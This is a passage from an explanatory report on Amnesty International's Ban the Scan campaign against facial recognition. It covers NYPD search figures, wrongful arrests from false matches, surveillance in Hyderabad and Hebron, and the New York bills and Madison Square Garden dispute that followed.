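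Amnesty adds that half of the searches took place in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the department's figures. The NYPD says it received 9,850 requests for comparison in all of 2019, or 45% of the three-year total. If the requests arrived evenly through the year, only about 7,600 came before 8 October, roughly a third of the total. Amnesty could still be right if a single request often led to several searches.

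The 9,850 requests produced 2,510 possible matches, about one for every four requests. The NYPD lists 68 murders, 66 rapes, 277 felony assaults, 386 robberies and 525 grand larcenies among them. These total 1,322, so nearly half of the possible matches were in other kinds of cases. Cahn had complained that the police sell the technology as a tool against violent crime and then use it on "crimes of poverty". The figures show that violent crimes accounted for a minority of the possible matches, but they do not identify the other offences or include the number of possible matches that were correct.

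### Derrick Ingram and the Brooklyn tenants

The campaign relied on individual stories long before it had the police records. The best known is that of Derrick Ingram, who co-founded Warriors in the Garden. On 7 August 2020, dozens of NYPD officers came to his apartment with dogs and a helicopter. They accused him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone at a protest on 14 June. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* says that the officers showed no warrant, falsely told him that his lawyer was with them, and threatened to break down the door. They left after five hours. Amnesty International UK's *Call to Ban Facial Recognition Technology that amplifies racist policing* says that by then Ingram was streaming the incident online and a crowd had gathered.

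A reporter saw an officer holding a printout from the NYPD's Facial Identification Section with Ingram's name and an Instagram picture of him. The NYPD has confirmed that it used facial recognition, although Amnesty writes that the police "seemingly" did. The Hill's *NYPD used facial recognition software during investigation targeting Black Lives Matter activist* quoted a spokeswoman as saying that officers had used the software "in accordance with department policy". The department said it compares a still from surveillance video with arrest photos, which does not explain the Instagram picture. Amnesty said at the campaign's launch that the NYPD had yet to give Ingram's defence adequate records of the search.

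The software correctly identified Ingram as the man the police wanted. His case also fits the rule that John Miller, the deputy commissioner, later described, of searching for faces from demonstrations only in cases such as an assault on an officer. The dispute is over what the police counted as an assault. Limiting searches to serious crimes gives protesters little protection if officers can justify a search by alleging that someone shouted too loudly, though one case cannot show how often they do so.

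The campaign's other early story took place at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a mostly Black housing complex in Brownsville, Brooklyn, with more than 700 homes. In July 2018 the landlord, Nelson Management Group, asked the state for permission to install facial recognition. Some tenants learned of the application only that autumn. After several of them handed out leaflets about it in a lobby, they received letters warning of fines for loitering, along with camera stills of themselves marked with their apartment numbers and the time.

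Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers, floor captains in the tenants' association, helped lead the opposition. In April 2019 Brooklyn Legal Services took the case to the state housing agency on behalf of 130 residents, and in November the landlord dropped the plan. The cameras that filmed the leafleting had no facial recognition, and the new system never operated, so the case provides no evidence of how the technology affects residents. But the landlord had used ordinary cameras against people who were organising, which gave the tenants good reason to fear a system that could also identify visitors.

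### Wrongful arrests

Wrongful arrests are the most direct evidence of harm from false matches. In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because of false matches (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Police in ten states, including New York, had made these arrests.

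The fifteenth person was Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through the software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up, and police used the match and the worker's choice to get an arrest warrant.

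The software had already selected a man who resembled the suspect, so the line-up did not independently confirm the match. A witness who sees an innocent lookalike among random faces is likely to choose the lookalike. According to the ACLU, the police also failed to tell the court that a worker had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, and that a search of licence plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

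The same weakness undermines a safeguard the NYPD relies on. Under the department's guidance, a match is not probable cause for an arrest, and a detective must corroborate it with other evidence. The department also says it knows of no false arrest in the city "on the basis of a facial recognition match", but S.T.O.P. (2025) describes the NYPD's arrest of Trevis Williams, a Black man, after a false match with a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Union Square. Williams was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn at the time of the incident. He was 8 inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect but still spent multiple nights in jail.

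Defenders of the technology blame the police work. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, argues that the system fails when officers treat its results as probable cause instead of leads they must investigate. Dillon's case supports this argument, because the police had evidence that should have stopped them. It also helps the campaign, because the officers did not do the checks meant to make a fallible tool safe.

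Courts are beginning to enforce that duty. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested over a fraudulent cheque presented at a bank he had not visited. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable. It may also do little for people in Dillon's position, whose arrests rest on both a match and a tainted line-up.

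Kentucky was not among the ACLU's ten states, so Osorio's case suggests that the true number is above 15. Other cases probably remain unknown, because a defendant may never learn that a face search led the police to them. No one can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many arrests across the country began with a search. The 15 cases do prove that ordinary police procedure can fail to catch a false match. The ACLU of Georgia describes a woman who lost her job over her arrest and was still recovering five years later.

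Most of the known victims are Black, although Dillon is white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The cases cannot show how much of this disparity comes from biased software and how much from unequal policing, and the campaign objects to both.

### Hyderabad

Amnesty took the campaign to India in November 2021 with the Internet Freedom Foundation and Article 19, a free expression organisation. They chose Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state, where the authorities were building a police command centre designed to handle footage from up to 600,000 cameras at once.

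Volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, and the researchers estimated that these covered about 54% of the area of Kala Pathar and 63% of Kishan Bagh. Like the New York survey, this measures only potential coverage, and two neighbourhoods cannot represent a city of many millions.

Amnesty's video analysts found more direct evidence of police conduct. They examined dozens of social media clips filmed between November 2019 and July 2021 and worked out where they were recorded. Some showed officers stopping people in the street to photograph them or take their fingerprints. In one, the police told people to remove their face masks for the picture. Viewers cannot tell from the clips whether officers then ran each photograph through facial recognition.

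Police in Hyderabad have defended their cameras as a way to deter crime and catch offenders. The command centre opened in August 2022. Officers stopped and photographed the activist S.Q. Masood during a lockdown in 2021, and he has since challenged the state's use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court.

### Hebron and East Jerusalem

The campaign's strongest evidence of live identification comes from the occupied Palestinian territory. Amnesty's researchers did fieldwork in Hebron and East Jerusalem in 2022 for *Automated Apartheid*, published in May 2023. They interviewed Palestinian residents and studied photographs and other public material. They also used testimony from current and former Israeli soldiers, collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of veterans who oppose the occupation.

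The soldiers described a system called Red Wolf at checkpoints in H2, the part of Hebron under full Israeli control, where about 33,000 Palestinians live alongside some 800 Israeli settlers. A camera scans each Palestinian who enters the checkpoint, and the software compares the face with databases that hold only Palestinians. If it finds a match, the soldiers see whether the person may pass or is wanted for questioning or arrest. If it finds no match, the soldiers can turn the person back, even if they live on the other side. The system also adds new faces to its database without consent, so it recognises more people over time.

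Red Wolf is much closer to the mass surveillance that the campaign describes than anything Amnesty has documented in New York. It scans people without individual suspicion, is used on only one population, and helps determine whether they can reach their homes.

Amnesty mapped cameras across 10 square kilometres of East Jerusalem, including the Old City and Sheikh Jarrah. It reported one or two cameras every five metres, and identified equipment from the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security. Residents told the researchers that surveillance discouraged them from protesting. This is more direct evidence of deterrence than the campaign offered at its launch, but people who live among soldiers and checkpoints have other reasons not to protest, and interviews cannot isolate the effect of the cameras.

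The account of Red Wolf relies heavily on the soldiers' testimony, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The Washington Post's 2021 report on a related phone app, Blue Wolf, also drew on testimony gathered by Breaking the Silence. The accounts are detailed enough to show how the checkpoints work, but they do not include how many people the system scans each day, how many it turns back or how often it is wrong.

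The Israeli army told the New York Times that it carried out necessary security operations while trying to limit harm to Palestinians' daily lives, and that it could not comment on its operational capabilities. Israel rejects Amnesty's description of its rule as apartheid. In March 2024 the Times reported that Israeli forces were also using facial recognition in Gaza, at first to look for hostages and later to find people with ties to Hamas. Israeli officers told the paper that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

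## The laws sought and what has been won

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, a 2020 New York City law, gave Amnesty its first chance to change police policy in the city. It makes the NYPD publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. The department released its drafts in January 2021 and had to accept public comments for 45 days. Amnesty launched Ban the Scan during that period, and the campaign's website helped New Yorkers write to the NYPD about facial recognition. The law gives residents no power to stop the police from using a technology, and the NYPD's policy still allows facial recognition searches.

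On the page of its closed global petition, Amnesty International thanks people for an "incredible wave of support" but does not say how many signed. The New York coalition has separate petitions for city and state laws, and its members testify at hearings, hold rallies and lobby legislators.

### The bills in New York

The coalition supports two city bills and four pairs of matching bills in the state Senate and Assembly.

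| Bill | Whom it would bind | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| City: Int 0213-2026 | Shops, arenas and other public accommodations | Committee hearing, 2 March 2026 |
| City: Int 0428-2026 | Owners of apartment buildings | Committee hearing, 2 March 2026 |
| State: S5609 / A1045 | Police | Sent to Senate Codes Committee, 25 February 2026 |
| State: S8223 / A6363 | Landlords | In Senate Judiciary Committee |
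| State: S8004 / A6211 | Public accommodations | Sent to a Senate committee, 7 January 2026 |
| State: S9643 / A6720 | Schools | Passed Senate, 1 June 2026; sent to Assembly Education Committee |

Int 0213 would bar public accommodations from using biometric technology to identify customers or verify their identity, according to *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026) on the bill tracker intro.nyc. It would therefore cover one-to-one verification as well as the one-to-many identification that Amnesty mainly opposes. Current city law only requires businesses that collect biometric data to post a sign at the entrance, as *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) explains.

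Under the 2024 version of the bill, New York City Council's *Int. No. 217*, customers could enforce the ban by suing a business without warning it first. They could recover $500 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees. The 2026 bill has the same $5,000 maximum, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026).

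Int 0428 would stop owners of buildings with at least three homes from using biometric technology to identify tenants or their guests. It would give tenants across the city the protection that those at Atlantic Plaza Towers had to win from their landlord.

Neither city bill would bind the police. The coalition's web page, Ban the Scan's *Your face is not a serial number*, confusingly describes the Council bills as also covering city government, but lists only Int 0213 and Int 0428. S.T.O.P. told EFF in 2024 that nobody had yet introduced the bill on government use, and still lists it without a number. The 2024 version of Int 0213 expressly exempts government agencies. In March 2026 campaigners asked the Council for a police ban in addition to the two bills, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before City Council Considers Bans* (2026).

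The state police bill comes closest to what Amnesty demanded in 2021. BillTrack50's *NY S05609* (2025) describes a ban on biometric surveillance by law enforcement, with narrow exceptions such as taking fingerprints during a lawful detention. The bill would also create a twelve-member task force to study the technology and recommend standards for possible regulated use, with a report due between January 2029 and January 2030. Amnesty and its partners argued in their 2021 open letter that further study was pointless, but the coalition now supports this bill, under which police use could later return.

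The landlord bill is older than the campaign. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8223* (2025) lists versions going back to the 2019–2020 session. Biometric Update's *New York landlords and police uses of facial recognition challenged* reported that Senator Brad Hoylman and Assemblywoman Latrice Walker introduced the first version after the dispute in Brownsville. The tenants and these two legislators deserve the credit for putting the issue before the state.

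The schools bill has advanced furthest in the state legislature. The Senate passed it by 38 votes to 22, according to LegiScan's *NY S09643* (2026). The bill would probably change less than the other three, because the state's education commissioner has already banned facial recognition in schools by regulation. According to NYCLU's *Biometrics in Schools Ban*, the bill would write that ban into law and expand it. Legislators will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of 2026, when the current legislature's term ends.

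### A majority without a vote

Council Member Shahana Hanif has introduced the public accommodations bill three times. She introduced the first version on 27 April 2023, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1014* (2023), and the second on 28 February 2024. Both lapsed when the Council's sessions ended. She introduced the third, Int 0213, on 29 January 2026.

The bill had 12 sponsors at its hearing in March that year. Guerrero (2026) reports in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* that it had 26 by 3 August, a bare majority of the 51-member Council. Lane counted 28 on 14 August, after the Council's Progressive Caucus had endorsed the bill.

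The city government changed its position too. Samuel Levine, the commissioner of consumer and worker protection, told the March hearing that his department had no expertise in the technology and took no position on the bill. In August he joined a rally outside Madison Square Garden and said it was "time to ban the scan". Hanif announced at the rally that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration supported her bill.

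Mamdani endorsed the bill in an interview that WIRED published on 3 November. According to S.T.O.P., he condemned the Garden's use of facial recognition and called the bill an "important response to this kind of issue". He had gone further as a state legislator by co-sponsoring the bill to ban police use, according to the New York State Assembly's *A01045 Summary*.

Council Speaker Julie Menin has great influence over which bills reach a vote, and in August she had not endorsed Int 0213. Hanif said the two were "in conversation", while Menin's office said only that the bills were going through the legislative process. On 12 November the Council passed Menin's own bill, which had 20 sponsors, against surveillance pricing, the practice of using customers' personal data to set their prices. By 3 December the Council had still not voted on Int 0213, although it had 29 sponsors, according to intro.nyc.

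The earlier homes bill also shows that majority sponsorship does not guarantee passage. It had 27 sponsors but lapsed at the end of the last session, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 425* (2024). Int 0213 has more time than its predecessors because the current session runs until the end of 2029.

### Why Madison Square Garden became the main target

Madison Square Garden's owner, James Dolan, used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing his company. In the best-known case, staff at Radio City Music Hall, another of the company's venues, turned away a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop because of the firm she worked for. Two state legislators whose districts include the area around the Garden raised its use of the technology with the Council in February 2023 (Hoylman-Sigal and Simone, 2023), two months before Hanif introduced her first bill.

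These cases are useful to the campaign because the software correctly recognised people who posed no apparent danger, and the company used the result to punish them for their employers' lawsuits.

In April 2026 WIRED reported that the Garden's security staff had used the system to track a trans woman's movements over two years, according to Democracy Now!'s *Facial Recognition Technology Used to Monitor Sports Fans at Madison Square Garden* (2026). In June Cox's *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (2026) described a company file of activists' criticisms of its facial recognition. Lane reports that hacked files included a three-page dossier on Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, one of the coalition's steering groups. A cyberattack that summer also exposed data about the Garden's visitors, which supported Hanif's argument that people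 cannot replace their faces after a leak as they would a stolen bank card.

A spokesperson for the Garden replied that people have always recognised each other's faces and that this now happens electronically. But electronic recognition works on a much larger scale. A guard can remember a few troublemakers, but could not pick out every employee of dozens of law firms in an arena crowd.

### The case made by shops and landlords

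Most businesses that use facial recognition have more ordinary reasons than Dolan's. The supermarket chain Fairway says that repeat shoplifters raise grocery costs for all customers, according to Guerrero. Retailers also argue that the software lets them spot known offenders without guards constantly watching, as Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance* reports. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with figures on how much theft the technology prevents. Mistakes can also harm customers. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after its system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters.

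The Partnership for New York City, an association of the city's largest employers, objects in *New York City Council Committee on Technology Int. 213-2025* (2026) that Int 0213 would take away services customers choose, such as faster entry to stadiums. It asks for exemptions for these services, for financial firms and for security.

Hanif said the 2024 version was not a blanket ban and allowed payment by palm scan and document checks at airports, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Shahana K. Hanif remarks on the scope of Intro 217* (2024). Its text does not clearly support her. It treats customers as consenting to the collection of their biometric data when they request a service that needs it, but has no matching exception to the ban on identifying or verifying them. The employers have a good argument for clearer wording.

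A security exemption would damage the bill far more. Shops looking for thieves could claim it, and so could an arena that called its blacklist a security measure. The exemption could therefore permit most of the scanning the campaign wants to stop.

Property owners make a different argument for the technology. Avery (2026), in *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council*, says it could help a building recognise someone whom a court has ordered to stay away from a tenant. This would benefit victims of domestic violence, although the system would have to scan other visitors to find that person. Avery also objects that Int 0213 would restrict photographs and identification numbers. The 2024 text partly supports the objection about photographs, because it deletes an exemption for images that no software analyses. It gives less support to the objection about numbers, because it defines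 biometric data as physical characteristics.

### What the New York campaign has changed

Int 0213 would limit businesses, whereas Amnesty directed its demand at government when it launched the campaign. The bill fits the broader position in the June 2021 open letter, but it would still allow the NYPD to run the searches that prompted the campaign.

Amnesty's share of the bill's progress is hard to separate from that of others. S.T.O.P. has been the more visible lobbyist, and its *Fighting Facial Recognition at City Hall* credits the first hearing on the bills, in 2023, to more than two years of work by the coalition. In a statement that New York City Council republished, Hanif linked her bill to her experience of growing up under surveillance as a Muslim New Yorker after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dolan's conduct gave legislators a simple example that voters could understand. Amnesty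 contributed a well-known name and its researcher Matt Mahmoudi, who called on the city to ban the technology when the Council considered the bills in March 2026.

New York's 2024 state budget banned the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subway, from using facial recognition to enforce fares. This is the clearest legal victory so far, though a small one. S.T.O.P. called it a major win for the coalition, but the coalition launched its state campaign only after the budget had passed. Its members had already campaigned in the city for years and may have influenced the result. S.T.O.P. does not say that the authority had been scanning passengers to enforce fares, so the ban may have prevented a new use rather than ended an existing one.

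Apart from this ban, the campaign's most concrete result in New York is the release of NYPD records through Amnesty's lawsuit. Meanwhile, private use has spread. In January 2026 Wegmans informed customers on signs at a Manhattan supermarket that it would collect data on their faces, eyes and voices, and a newly redesigned 42-storey tower nearby advertised entry by facial recognition. An official told the March hearing that the city has no complete inventory of the biometric data its own agencies hold.

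### Results outside New York

In India, the Telangana High Court could decide in S.Q. Masood's case whether police may use facial recognition without a specific law. Masood argues that the practice is neither necessary nor proportionate. In January 2022 the court asked the state government to respond, but the Hyderabad command centre still opened that August. Masood had first complained to the police in May 2021, six months before Amnesty brought its campaign to the city. The Internet Freedom Foundation, Amnesty's partner there, helped him with the case. Amnesty mainly publicised the dispute and added its research on the city's cameras.

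Amnesty and its allies won part of what they wanted in Europe. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, therefore lets police use it for purposes much like those on Liberty's list for Britain: finding missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and officers normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. The Act also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, a practice Amnesty had condemned. It still permits retrospective searches under certain conditions and does not ban exports. Amnesty was one of many organisations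 that lobbied for a full ban, and European Digital Rights led a large coalition of its own.

Amnesty asked for a ban on live facial recognition in Scotland in 2025, when Police Scotland was not using it but was consulting the public about whether to start.

In September 2026, members of the US Congress reintroduced a bill for a federal moratorium that was first introduced in 2020, before Ban the Scan began. Earlier versions would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress authorised it, a weaker measure than the permanent ban Amnesty wants. They would also have withheld some federal grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits, putting financial pressure on New York to restrain the NYPD.
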